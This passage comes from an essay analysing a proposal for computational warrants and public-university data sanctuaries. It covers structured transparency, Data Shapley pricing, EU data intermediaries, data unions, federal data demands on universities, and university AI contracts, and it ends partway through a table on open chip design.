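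American medical research usually relies on data-use agreements. Under HIPAA, a hospital can give researchers records without names or street addresses if the researchers promise to use them only for stated purposes and not to identify anyone. But a promise is weak protection once the recipient has a copy. In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's terms. Facebook found out in 2015 and obtained written assurances from both that they had deleted the data, but journalists reported in 2018 that copies still existed. Under a computational warrant, Kogan would not have received a copy of the data to pass on.

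### Sniffer dogs and safe-deposit boxes

Researchers worked out most of this idea before Clark named it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as enforcing agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

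They identify three obstacles. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can do anything with it. The bundling problem is that people often have to reveal more than they want to. For example, a driving licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals their home address. The third obstacle is oversight. A trusted third party can reduce the first two problems, but it sees everything, so someone has to oversee it, and that overseer needs oversight too.

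Their framework has five parts, which match the drug company's warrant closely:

- Input privacy keeps the records hidden during the computation.
- Output privacy, here the added noise, stops the company from working backwards from 312 to a patient.
- Input verification shows that the records are genuine.
- Output verification shows that the right program ran.
- Flow governance settles who can change the rules, and they compare it to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys.

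That last comparison suggests a good design for a warrant. The sanctuary, a patients' representative and an outside reviewer could each hold a key, so that none of them could approve a new program alone. Trask and colleagues also say that the copy problem can never truly be solved, which is why the illustration still needs a contract for the answer.

Trask leads OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this kind of analysis. Its mission, according to its *Structured Transparency* page, is "to create the public network for non-public information". Clark's slogan, "a public architecture for private information", is nearly the same, though OpenMined isn't among the people and groups he thanks.

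In a statement to the US Senate, Trask proposed applying the method to AI companies. Outside researchers would query a company's AI system without seeing the system or its data, and the company would only have to consider "should this specific question about this specific AI system be answered?" Clark could propose the same method for disputes like the one over ChatGPT's logs. A warrant could let the publishers run an agreed search and receive only the matches, instead of millions of whole conversations.

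### Choosing which answers to support

Training remains the hardest case. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* attributes the scarcity to "use bundling", in which a data owner must either help a model with every answer it will ever give or refuse to help at all, and most refuse. The proposed remedy, attribution-based control, would let data owners choose which answers to support and users choose which sources to rely on.

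Ordinary training makes that impossible because it adds contributions together. If a model stores only the number 7, nobody can tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or from 2 + 5. Under OpenMined's design, developers would train a shared core on what many sources have in common, such as grammar and arithmetic, and use differential privacy to filter out anything specific to one source. Each owner's particular knowledge would stay in a separate store, which the model would consult when answering questions. An owner could then withdraw by closing the store.

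That would let owners permit the use of their data one answer at a time, whereas training is close to a sale. But it depends on three assumptions that OpenMined says still need testing: that networks can separate common knowledge from specific knowledge, that developers can divide the specific part by source, and that the model can efficiently recombine the parts. Privacy noise also reduces accuracy, from 98.3% to 90% in an experiment on recognising handwritten digits.

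OpenMined also exaggerates how much useful data the method could unlock. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control* compares training sets of hundreds of terabytes with the 180 to 200 zettabytes that the world has digitised, much of which is presumably video, duplicates and machine logs. The gap is much smaller, though still large, for human writing. By OpenMined's own count, people produce about 3,500 times as much text each year as the largest training sets contain. Most of that text is email and chat. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm want a programme to develop the method, modelled on ARPANET, the government-funded network that preceded the internet.

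### Europe's missing middlemen

The European Union has already tried to create neutral markets for data. Its Data Governance Act of 2022 set rules for data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. An intermediary may charge for its service, but it can't sell the data or build its own products from it, according to the European Commission's *EU register of data intermediation services*. It must also be a separate legal entity from its owner's other businesses. These rules resemble Clark's separation of powers, but they separate the broker from the data's user, while Clark wants to separate the data's holder from whoever computes on it.

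Officials expected 100 to 150 intermediaries. Only 27 had registered by November 2025, according to a Commission staff paper in the Council of the EU's document register. By May 2026 the Commission's list had grown to 33 intermediaries in eight countries, with two-thirds of them in France and the Netherlands. Some, such as Real Data 4 Real Estate, seem meant more for businesses than for individuals.

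Governments were partly to blame, since the Commission had to open proceedings against 18 countries that hadn't notified it of a supervisory authority. But the intermediaries also struggled to make money. They couldn't offer services that customers might pay for, namely combining data with other sources and analysing it across sectors. Half the respondents at a meeting of the EU's data innovation board found the separate-entity rule especially burdensome.

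The Commission now wants to make registration voluntary and drop that rule. It estimates that this could attract 21 to 36 more intermediaries, but it calculates the increase from a base of 150, the number it once hoped for. The same percentage increases applied to the 27 that existed would add about four to six.

A 2026 text from the Council of the EU also calls the rules "overly stringent". The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objects that lighter safeguards, among other changes, would shift control towards the companies that hold data. Two European Parliament committees have drafted their own intermediary rules, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with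 Parliament come next.

Europe's experience suggests that a market dependent on neutral brokers would struggle. A publicly funded sanctuary would have the advantage of not needing to make a profit, but someone would still have to pay for it.

### Sharing out 70

Even if the brokers existed, they would still need a way to set prices. Data is hard to price because its value depends on what the buyer already has. For example, if two hospitals have similar patients, a buyer could earn 60 from either hospital's dataset alone, but only 70 from both.

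In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. Each dataset's share is the average of what it contributes across all the orders in which the datasets could be added. Whichever of A and B comes first contributes 60 and the other contributes 10, so each gets a share of 35, and the two shares add up to 70.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, applied this to machine learning. They let *V*(*S*) be the score of a model trained on a set of data *S*, such as its accuracy on new patients. With *n* sources, the value of source *i* is

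φ<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|),

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*. Up to a constant, this is the only formula that meets three conditions. A source that never changes the score gets nothing. Two sources that always add the same amount get equal values. And if the total score is a sum of separate scores, each source's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

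A competitive market wouldn't produce these prices. Once the buyer has one dataset, the other is worth only 10. If A asks for 35 and B asks for 34, the buyer takes only B's dataset. Selling one more copy costs a hospital almost nothing, so each would rather cut its price than earn nothing. Both prices fall to 10, and the buyer pays 20 for data worth 70. If a third hospital had similar records that added nothing to the other two, prices would fall towards zero.

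Datasets that complement each other have the opposite problem. A pharmacy may know who took a drug, and a hospital may know who fell ill. Neither can show on its own whether the drug is dangerous, so each could demand nearly the whole 70, and the deal might collapse. Somebody would therefore have to impose Shapley's shares, and a buyer who can pay 20 has no reason to accept them.

The shares are also hard to calculate. A thousand patients form more than 10<sup>300</sup> possible groups, and the exact formula requires training a model on each. Ghorbani and Zou use random samples instead. They put the patients in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain the model after each addition, and stop once further patients barely change the score. Then they repeat this with new orders and average the results. This is practical for a small model, but a company can't retrain a large language model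 thousands of times to calculate what it owes.

Ghorbani and Zou's experiments with UK Biobank, a store of health data from British volunteers, show that the resulting payments could be odd. When they trained a model to predict colon cancer from records at 22 health centres, the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest sign of risk in the full dataset, but in Nottingham the people with and without cancer were of similar ages. Nottingham's patients would presumably earn nothing, though they had given up as much privacy as everyone else. Ghorbani and Zou point out that these values apply only to a particular task, model and set of other data, so the same patients could be valuable for another study.

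Hospital A could also cheat by registering a second copy of its data under another name. The Shapley formula would then give the two copies about 43 between them, up from 35, and B's share would fall to about 27. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) notes that the values also assume a fixed dataset and take a lot of computation to update as more data arrives. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) cites an argument that it is hard to preserve privacy during the calculation. Finding out what the data is worth requires training models on it, so even setting the price needs a warrant.

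### When your relatives sell

Selling personal data can affect people other than the seller, because one person's data often reveals something about others. About 270,000 people installed Kogan's quiz app, which also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. In 2018 Californian police used DNA that a serial killer's distant relatives had uploaded to a genealogy site to identify him, although he had never uploaded his own.

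*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes data too cheap. The paper measures information by how much it reduces the error in a company's guesses about a person. In the following example, two people's characteristics have a correlation of 0.9, and each values her privacy twice as much as the company values the information. Ideally, neither would sell her data.

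If one of them sold alone, she would want 1.00 to make up for her lost privacy. But once the other has sold, the company can already guess a good deal about her, and she has lost 0.81 whatever she does. Selling her own data costs her only another 0.44, so she accepts that price. The other woman reasons in the same way. Each ends up with 0.44 for a total loss of 1.25, and the company pays 0.89 for both, less than it would have paid for one. In general, when both sell, the price is

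*p* = *v*(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)),

where *v* is the value a person puts on her privacy, relative to the company's value for the information, and ρ is the correlation.

A low price therefore doesn't prove that people care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that banning the market can leave people better off overall. They find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, which weakens any hope that rival buyers would bid up the price of a warrant.

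They suggest that an intermediary could remove the part of each person's data that predicts things about others. That would work for advertising, where the company wants to know about the person who sold the data. But medical researchers pay for what one patient's data reveals about others. Sharing medical data also often benefits others, as when the drug company learns that its product is dangerous, so people may share too little rather than too much.

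Warrants can help distinguish these cases because they specify the use. A rule could permit drug-safety studies and forbid insurers from using the data to set premiums. But one person's consent is no reason to permit a use that mostly harms others. The reviewer would have to represent people who aren't party to the deal, and a market gives nobody a reason to pay for that.

### A request every few hours

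Narrow permissions also mean more requests. Suppose a person receives 40 a week, each taking a minute to read and paying five cents. She would spend about 35 hours a year reading them and earn $104, or $3 an hour. The $4 drug study is worth a few minutes of attention, but most commercial uses of one person's data are worth far less.

People already give up when the requests are only about cookies. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that each American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Design also affects whether people consent. In a 2020 experiment by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, removing the reject button from the first page of a consent notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

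EU governments now want fewer cookie banners, but only to a point, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The same package would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics call this a blanket permission and that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart. Europe may therefore deal with consent fatigue partly by letting companies use personal data without asking, which is the opposite of Clark's approach.

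Rules set in advance would cut the number of requests. But a rule like "yes to medical research" covers thousands of studies, and the broader the rule, the closer it gets to the general permission that warrants are supposed to replace. A personal AI agent could read every request and apply more detailed preferences. That might work quite well now, as long as the company supplying the agent doesn't also buy data.

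### Should anyone be able to sell privacy?

Some people object to the sale itself. In 2017 the EU's data protection supervisor compared the market for personal data to the market for live human organs, and argued that the existence of such a market is no reason to approve it in law. Critics worry that poor people will sell data that rich people can afford to keep. In 2023 the company behind Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth about $50 to have their irises scanned. Around 350,000 people had signed up by the time the government suspended the scheme.

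Clark can reply that people give up much less by selling a warrant than by selling an iris scan, since the buyer gets one answer and no copy of the data. He can also point out that companies already take the data without paying. This reply works for small, harmless uses, but it is weaker when someone who needs money agrees to 100 small uses that together reveal a lot.

*The Public Trust in Data* (Huq, 2022) proposes a public trust as an alternative to individual property rights in personal data. American states already hold navigable waters in trust for the public, which limits the states' power to sell those waters. The trustees of a data trust could allow useful research and forbid harmful uses without asking each person to set a price, and they could consider the relatives and friends whom the data also describes. But people would have less say over their own records and would have to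 rely on the trustees.

The market is also hard to reconcile with Clark's larger aim of making intelligence common infrastructure, because nobody will pay for information that is free to all. Nick Vincent, who writes about data policy, calls this conflict between data markets and open knowledge "a really big deal". A sanctuary could charge companies and let public researchers in for free, but somebody would have to decide which users belonged in each group.

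### Bargaining together

The best answer to most of these problems is for people to sell as a group. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that society should treat data at least partly as people's work, rather than as capital that technology companies get for free. A few dominant buyers now benefit from not paying for it. The co-authors suggest that competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could balance the buyers' power. Two of them, Lanier and Weyl, also hope that paid data work could give people income and a sense of purpose if machines take over many jobs.

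The two-hospital example shows how much a union could gain. A and B earn 10 each if they sell separately. If they refuse to sell either dataset unless the buyer pays for both, they can ask for up to 70 together. But if a third hospital with similar data stays outside the union and sells cheaply, the union's data adds only 10 and the union loses most of its bargaining power. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument supports the same conclusion, because outsiders' data also reveals things about the members. A data union therefore has to include most of the people or institutions whose data could substitute for its own.

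RadicalxChange's *Data Coalitions and Escrow Agents* combines bargaining groups with agents that manage members' rights. Another option is a data trust, whose trustees have a legal duty to act for the people the data describes. Either could also deal with consent fatigue, since one professional negotiator could read requests on behalf of a million members.

The largest scheme of this kind may be Vana, which began as an MIT class project. According to Winn's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, more than a million people contribute data to Vana's network and help govern how AI developers train on that data. That is an impressive number of volunteers, but a tiny fraction of Reddit's user base.

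Actual payments have mostly been small. The table gives reported figures for four schemes that paid individuals for data, and for ASCAP, an American society that licenses public performances of its members' music.

| Scheme | What people provided | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Datacoup, 2014 | Card purchases and social media activity | Up to $8 a month |
| Facebook Research, until 2019 | Nearly everything they did on their phones | Up to $20 a month |
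| LunaDNA, 2018 | A whole genome | Shares worth about $21 |
| Worldcoin in Kenya, 2023 | An iris scan | About $50 |
| ASCAP, 2024 | The right to perform their songs | About $1.7 billion among more than a million members |

ASCAP pays its members an average of roughly $1,600, though most of the money goes to successful songwriters. It does so much better partly because copyright law makes radio stations, bars and streaming services get permission, and partly because its catalog includes so much popular music that a station can't easily do without it. People selling their purchase histories have neither advantage. Patients with a rare disease could come much closer to ASCAP's position, since a drug company might need nearly all of them.

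Data unions would also share ASCAP's antitrust problem, because competitors who agree on a price may be breaking the law. American law exempts trade unions and farmers' cooperatives, but has no comparable exemption for people who sell data. The government sued ASCAP, which has operated under a court settlement since 1941. If ASCAP and a customer can't agree on a fee, a federal judge sets one. A data union strong enough to raise prices would probably need an exemption from Congress or similar court supervision.

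## Could public universities anchor such a system?

Clark's market needs someone to look after the records, check the programs and turn down harmful requests, and he wants public universities to do it. In his memo for Isolarii, he describes the university as the source of much of the specialised knowledge that AI models train on, and calls the public university a "hinge" for schools, libraries and research hospitals.

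Universities are a sensible choice for research, because some already run secure archives much like those in the plan. They would be less dependable as protection from governments, which fund them and can legally demand much of their data. They also have little practice bargaining with AI companies, since most deal with those companies as customers.

### How Stanford helped build Silicon Valley

Clark attributes Stanford's success to federal research, intellectual property, finance and recruitment. Historians would agree about the federal research. Frederick Terman, who ran Stanford's engineering school after the Second World War, used military contracts to build up its electronics laboratories. The university also leased land to technology companies from 1951 and taught their engineers part-time.

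But Stanford learned from local companies too. In *Making Silicon Valley* (2006), the historian Christophe Lécuyer traced the region's electronics industry back to makers of radios and vacuum tubes in the 1930s. In 1957 Stanford sent a young engineer, James Gibbons, to learn how to make silicon devices at a nearby company founded by William Shockley, who had co-invented the transistor at Bell Labs. Gibbons brought the technique back to the university.

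Clark's list also leaves out the customer. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that companies made, at prices few other buyers would have paid. A public system would also need a patient buyer. State agencies could be that buyer because they have many unanswered questions about schools, hospitals and prisons, but they have far less money than the Pentagon had.

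The best-known law on university patents, the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, came too late to explain Silicon Valley's rise. Before the act, federal agencies often kept the patents on inventions they had paid for. The act let universities own and license those inventions if they shared the royalties with the inventors. But Stanford opened a licensing office in 1970, and David Mowery and colleagues showed in *Ivory Tower and Industrial Innovation* (2004) that university patenting was growing before the act.

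Google came out of this system. Larry Page and Sergey Brin worked out its method of ranking web pages as Stanford graduate students, partly with federal money for research on digital libraries. Stanford patented the method, licensed it to their company in return for shares, and later sold the shares for $336 million. Google, Clark's main example of a private architecture over public information, therefore came from the university he holds up as a model.

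Public universities could avoid repeating this by licensing their inventions to everyone on the same terms. Stanford and the University of California did so with their early patents on gene splicing, and still earned about $255 million from several hundred companies.

### A working model in Wales

The best precedent I know of for a data sanctuary is the SAIL Databank at Swansea University, a public university in Wales. Since 2007 it has linked health, school and other records covering about five million past and present residents, so a researcher could use it to study, for example, whether children with asthma do worse in exams.

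1. A hospital splits each child's record in two and puts the same row number on both halves.
2. It sends the name, birth date and address to a health service body, and the diagnosis to Swansea.
3. The health service body replaces the identity with a code and sends Swansea only the code and the row number.
4. Swansea uses the row number to attach the code to the diagnosis. Exam results go through the same process, and the same child gets the same code.
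5. The researcher analyses the linked records through a remote connection. Staff check the results before releasing them.

A panel that includes members of the public reviews each SAIL project beforehand. SAIL divides power differently from Clark's plan. It separates people's names from the facts about them, but Swansea both stores those facts and hosts the computing. Someone with an unusual combination of illnesses and exam results might still be recognisable, so the university has to control who can access the data.

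Wales has one public health service, but an American state would have to bring together many hospital companies and insurers. American public universities have started on a smaller scale. The University of Oklahoma's *Introducing Prometheus 42* (2025) announces a secure enclave for sensitive social science data, and the University of Iowa's *Data Enclave Implementation Sub Project* (2023) describes part of a three-year project to build a health-data resource.

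The US Census Bureau also has more than 30 secure research centres, most of them at universities. Researchers must pass a background check and swear to keep the data confidential for life, and anyone who breaks that oath risks up to five years in prison. The data stays on the bureau's own computers, so the university mainly supplies a secure room. This arrangement controls access well, but it offers no independence from the federal government.

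For books, public universities have come closer to what Clark wants. The University of Michigan hosts HathiTrust, a collection of more than 18 million volumes scanned from libraries. Indiana University and the University of Illinois built a research centre for it around "data capsules". A researcher installs software on a virtual computer, which then switches to a secure mode where it can read the books but can't reach the internet. A reviewer checks the results before they leave the capsule. This lets scholars count words across copyrighted novels without receiving the novels. But an AI company's result would be a trained model, and a reviewer couldn't tell which passages it had memorised by reading its billions of numbers.

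### Which federal demands a university can refuse

In American politics, "sanctuary" usually means refusing to help with deportations. The law professors Fatma Marouf and Huyen Pham apply it to data in "Sanctuary and the Data State", a forthcoming essay. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Marouf & Pham on Data Sanctuaries* (2026), they argue that immigration enforcement now depends on combining data from federal agencies, state offices and commercial brokers. Keeping immigration officers out of local jails therefore protects people less than it used to. They propose five kinds of rule, which a university might apply like this:

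- Data minimisation: the library erases the record of a loan when the book comes back.
- Purpose limitation: the hospital uses an address to send out appointments, and nobody uses it to find the patient for another reason.
- Access controls: a campus police officer can't open counselling records.
- Broker regulation: software suppliers may not resell what they collect.
- Limits on aggregation: nobody merges health, library and enrolment records into one profile.

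The first and last of these rules conflict with Clark's ambitions. Marouf and Pham want institutions to collect and combine less data, whereas a university that anchored schools, libraries and hospitals would bring more records within reach of one organisation. Clark could reduce the conflict by leaving records with their current holders and having the university only coordinate calculations between them.

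Because a public university is part of a state, it has one legal argument that Stanford lacks. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't make local officials run background checks on gun buyers. Lawyers call this the anti-commandeering rule. Schwartz's *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0* (2026) explains that the Court left open whether the rule also covers demands for information alone, and argues that it should. Just Security's *States Can Fight Federal Overreach by Protecting State Data* agrees and urges states to make the argument in court more often.

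Clark's market could weaken that argument. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld a federal law restricting what states do with drivers' records. It reasoned that the records were an article of commerce and that the law regulated states, along with private resellers, as suppliers to a market. A university that sold computational warrants would look much more like such a supplier than a university that kept records only for teaching and medicine.

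Most federal demands are also tied to federal funding. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal funds. The Department of Agriculture later threatened to withhold food-stamp money from states that didn't hand over recipients' addresses, Social Security numbers and immigration status. At least 27 states had complied by October 2025, but 22 sued, and in February 2026 a judge blocked the threat against them, Schwartz reports.

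States have done less well with Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In December 2025 a judge stopped the health department from sharing patients' sensitive medical information with immigration authorities but let it share basic biographical, contact and location details. Sharing a home address may be more dangerous than sharing medical information for a patient who fears deportation.

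The most relevant case for a university sanctuary dates from August 2026, when federal departments demanded truck drivers' licence records from a non-profit that stores them for the states. The non-profit was poorly placed to refuse because it depended partly on federal money. Twenty-one states sued, arguing partly that handing over the data would break their contracts with the non-profit. Within a week a judge had temporarily blocked the transfer of more than 17 million people's records, according to Just Security. A university would be just as exposed, so anyone who places data with it should insist on a contract that gives them the right to go to court.

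| Federal demand | Can a public university refuse? |
|---|---|
| An informal request | Yes, unless a law requires disclosure |
| An order to run part of a federal programme | Yes, under *Printz* |
| An order only to hand over information | Unsettled |
| A condition on federal money | Yes, if it can do without the money or persuade a court that the condition is unlawful |
| A law that binds private institutions equally | Probably not |
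| A valid search warrant or court order | No, though it can ask a judge to narrow it |
| Data produced under a federal research grant | Usually not, because grant rules let the government obtain it |
| Enrolment details of students on visas | Not if it wants to go on admitting them |

New America's *Protect Data to Preserve Public Trust* points out that many requests have legal flaws, so a university should ask for the legal basis before it sends anything. Refusing can work. The Justice Department sued 29 states and the District of Columbia for voters' personal information, and by StateScoop's count, six states had got their cases dismissed and one had settled and handed over the data. But universities don't always refuse. In September 2025, the University of California, Berkeley told about 160 students and employees that it had given their names to federal officials investigating antisemitism.

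Medical research already has a stronger protection, the certificate of confidentiality. Since 2017 the National Institutes of Health has issued one automatically for sensitive research it funds. It bars researchers from disclosing participants' identifiable information in court or other legal proceedings unless the participant consents. It doesn't cover ordinary hospital or student files, and it has exceptions, such as for reporting infectious diseases. This is a good reason for Clark to begin with research data, and to ask Congress or state legislatures for similar protection for anything else.

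### When the state is the one asking

The rule against commandeering, which protects states from the federal government, doesn't protect a public university from its own state. In January 2023 the office of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told public universities to report how many people had sought gender-affirming treatment at their clinics. In many states, politicians also appoint public universities' trustees and set their budgets. A private university would be safer in this respect.

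The best defence would be to divide the decryption keys among institutions in several states, so that no governor could obtain the data by pressuring one university president. Courts could still order the other institutions to cooperate, but someone would have to persuade each court. A state could also forbid its university to join, which would leave the people who most need a sanctuary without one.

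Public-records laws create another risk, because they let anyone request documents from a state institution. Courts have disagreed about how far these laws reach into research. Virginia's supreme court let the University of Virginia withhold a climate scientist's emails in 2014, but Arizona courts later ordered the University of Arizona to release similar ones. Public-records laws commonly exempt medical and student files. A legislature could also exempt records in a sanctuary, while requiring the sanctuary to publish every program it runs and who asked for it. The public could then check the institution without reading anyone's file.

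### Half a million ChatGPT accounts

Public universities already have large contracts with AI companies, but as buyers. California State University signed an 18-month deal with OpenAI in early 2025 for about $17 million, without competitive bidding, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). The deal was for ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities. In May 2026 the university renewed it for three years while facing $144 million in budget cuts, Local News Matters (2026) reports.

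The table compares that renewal with two other deals. The Colorado terms come from Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026). The University of California price comes from the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), and the number of people comes from Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

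| University system | Price a year | Length | People covered | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California State | $13 million | 3 years | About 533,000 | $24 |
| Colorado | $2 million | 3 years | Up to 100,000 | $20 |
| University of California | $1.2 million | 1 year | About 565,000 | $2 |

The contracts may allow different amounts of use, so the prices aren't strictly comparable. The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026) reports that only about 47% of Cal State's staff and students had activated their accounts by September, which puts the cost at roughly $52 per active account.

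All three deals met resistance. More than 1,600 people had signed a petition against Cal State's renewal by March (Mills Rodrigo, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, 2026). An article from the American Association of University Professors contrasted the first contract with one campus's proposal to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track faculty members. Faculty at the University of California called its deal "unwise" (LAist, *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT*, 2026).

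The dispute in Colorado was partly about data. Under the contract, student data remains the university's property and OpenAI can't sell it (Colorado Public Radio, *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout*, 2026). The university says that OpenAI won't train its public models on the data. But faculty feared that the company could use anonymized conversations to improve its products, and that police or journalists could obtain chat logs. The university delayed students' access to ChatGPT until at least mid-August (Axios, *CU delays ChatGPT access for students*, 2026). It opened an AI hub in Denver that October (Gonzales, *CU Denver officials believe a new hub could offer lessons to students*, 2026).

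Administrators can fairly reply that a contract with some protection was better than none, because about 28,000 people at the Boulder campus were already using public AI tools through their university email accounts. Two professors at Cal State similarly argued that people's data would be less secure without ChatGPT Edu.

The universities are therefore paying, in part, to keep their data out of OpenAI's models. Clark wants OpenAI to pay the universities instead. Universities could begin by negotiating together for more than a discount, such as a right to audit what the company does with conversations. The three systems have more than a million potential users between them, which ought to give them some influence, especially as rival companies could supply a similar chatbot.

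### Selling scholarship, or giving it away

Academic publishers have been quicker to sell texts to AI companies. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024, and Wiley reported $40 million for the year to April 2025. Professors wrote most of these texts as part of their university jobs, but publishers usually hold the rights. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained that nobody had asked them. Johns Hopkins University Press let its authors opt out in 2025 and told them to expect less than $100 a title.

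Universities have commercial interests of their own. In 2024 a vendor offered AI developers 85 hours of recorded academic speech and 829 student papers from the University of Michigan for $25,000. Students had consented years earlier to the use of this material for research. The university said the vendor had given out inaccurate information, and it told the vendor to stop. A task force at the University of Illinois System adopted the principle that the system's Board of Trustees owns institutional data. This is hard to reconcile with Clark's idea that people should grant permission for each use of their information.

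A university that earned a share of every warrant would be tempted to approve too many. Its hospital might also want to sell the data to a drug company that its professors do research for. The sanctuary would need its own board, including patients and students, and a rule that keeps its income out of the university's general budget. SAIL's use of outside reviewers shows that a university can accept some independent oversight.

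Libraries have mostly chosen to give material away. In June 2025 Harvard released about 983,000 public-domain books as training data, with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI. The books contain 242 billion tokens, about 1.6% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. The release helps small developers who couldn't scan a library themselves, and it makes knowledge common infrastructure. But it gives Harvard no say over how the books are used.

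Harvard's law library has also protected data from deletion, copying 311,000 federal datasets between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Public Data Project*. A sanctuary that held both public data and medical records would need opposite rules for copying them, because public data is safest when many libraries have copies, while each extra copy of a medical record is another chance for it to leak.

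### Whose computers?

A sanctuary also needs machines, and the University of Utah's supercomputer, Redtail, shows that a public university can run its own. Gayton (2026) reports in *University of Utah retains operational sovereignty with Redtail* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped design and install it, the state and donors helped pay for it, and university staff now decide who may use it. The account comes from an interview in a series tied to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, so it is unlikely to give much detail on the university's dependence on its supplier.

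The University of Michigan is planning a much larger computing facility, costing $1.25 billion, with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. University leaders promise advances in medicine, clean energy and climate science. Joy Rohde, who teaches at Michigan, argues in STPP's *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* that similar partnerships since the Second World War show grave risks for research and teaching, and she wants the whole university to debate the plan. Military funding also helped Stanford's laboratories grow, so the Michigan facility may be the closest modern example of the model Clark admires. Patients might reasonably hesitate to store their records in a sanctuary if it were in the same building as a weapons lab.

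PARAPET, the project closest to Clark's technical plan, is far cheaper. Quintana reports in *The U joins two other universities on $5M NSF grant* that three public universities, San Diego State, Arizona State and Utah, have $5 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to build it over five years. PARAPET will let researchers compute on encrypted data and train shared AI models without pooling their records.

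One of its methods is to train a model where the data already is. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients trains a copy of a model and one of its numbers becomes 0.30. A hospital with 3,000 patients trains another copy, and the same number becomes 0.50. A common method takes an average weighted by the number of patients:

(1,000 × 0.30 + 3,000 × 0.50) / 4,000 = 0.45.

The hospitals send only such numbers and start the next round of training from the average. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct records from the numbers, so the hospitals may need to add noise to them or combine them using secure multiparty computation. University of Minnesota's *Ali Anwar Leads 3-Year $1.1M NSF Grant for Privacy Preservation Systems* (2026) describes a testbed for such protections that the university is building with two other public universities. Boston University, which is private, has $1.2 million for an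 open platform that will combine secure multiparty computation with trusted execution environments, according to its *$1.2M NSF Award for Privacy-Preserving Cloud Analytics Testbed* (2026).

### Paying for it and keeping it safe

San Diego State belongs to the Cal State system, which pays OpenAI thirteen times as much each year as the NSF pays for PARAPET. The money for a modest sanctuary therefore exists, but universities have chosen to spend it on something else. Warrant fees would bring in money only slowly. At the $6,000 per study that the sanctuary kept in the blood-thinner illustration, a sanctuary would need about 167 studies a year to match PARAPET's $1 million.

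Relying on federal grants would be risky. The NSF cancelled more than 1,500 of them in 2025. That summer the government suspended $584 million in research funding at the University of California, Los Angeles and demanded a settlement of around $1 billion. Within about two months, a judge had ordered it to restore most of the grants, but a sanctuary that had to lay off its security staff in the meantime would have been in serious trouble. A sanctuary would need state money or an endowment to cover its basic costs, with federal grants only for new projects.

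Universities also have a poor record on security. The University of California, San Francisco paid a $1.14 million ransom in 2020 after criminals locked files at its medical school. In 2023 the University of Michigan cut its campuses off from the internet to contain an intrusion, and later found that the attackers had reached data on about 230,000 people. Campus networks are hard to defend because thousands of students and visitors connect their own devices and many departments run their own systems.

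Commercial specialists aren't necessarily safer, as the PowerSchool breach showed, and a sanctuary wouldn't have to share the campus network. PARAPET's designers plan to admit only approved users on secured networks and to encrypt the data, so a thief who copied it could do little with it unless the keys were stored in the same place. The university could leave the keys with the hospitals and schools that supplied the records, which would also stop its own administrators from opening the data at a politician's request.

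## Can chips and computing power be open and cooperatively owned?

Even if its hospitals keep the decryption keys, a university has to run the agreed programs on somebody's computers. Clark's last two components, "Open silicon" and "Cooperative infrastructure and affordability", concern those computers, but Isolarii's contents list gives only their titles. Parts of both already exist. Anyone can use an open instruction set and a few open chip designs, and small cooperatives run AI models for their members. But nobody can make a modern AI chip from published manufacturing rules, and the cooperatives depend on models that others paid to train.

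### Four layers of a chip

A chip can be open in one respect and secret in all others, so it helps to separate the layers.

| Layer | What it settles | Open examples | How far they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Which operations a processor can perform | RISC-V | Billions of chips, mostly small ones |
| Circuit design | How the chip carries them out | OpenTitan, Slice-1 | Security chips in production, simple general processors |
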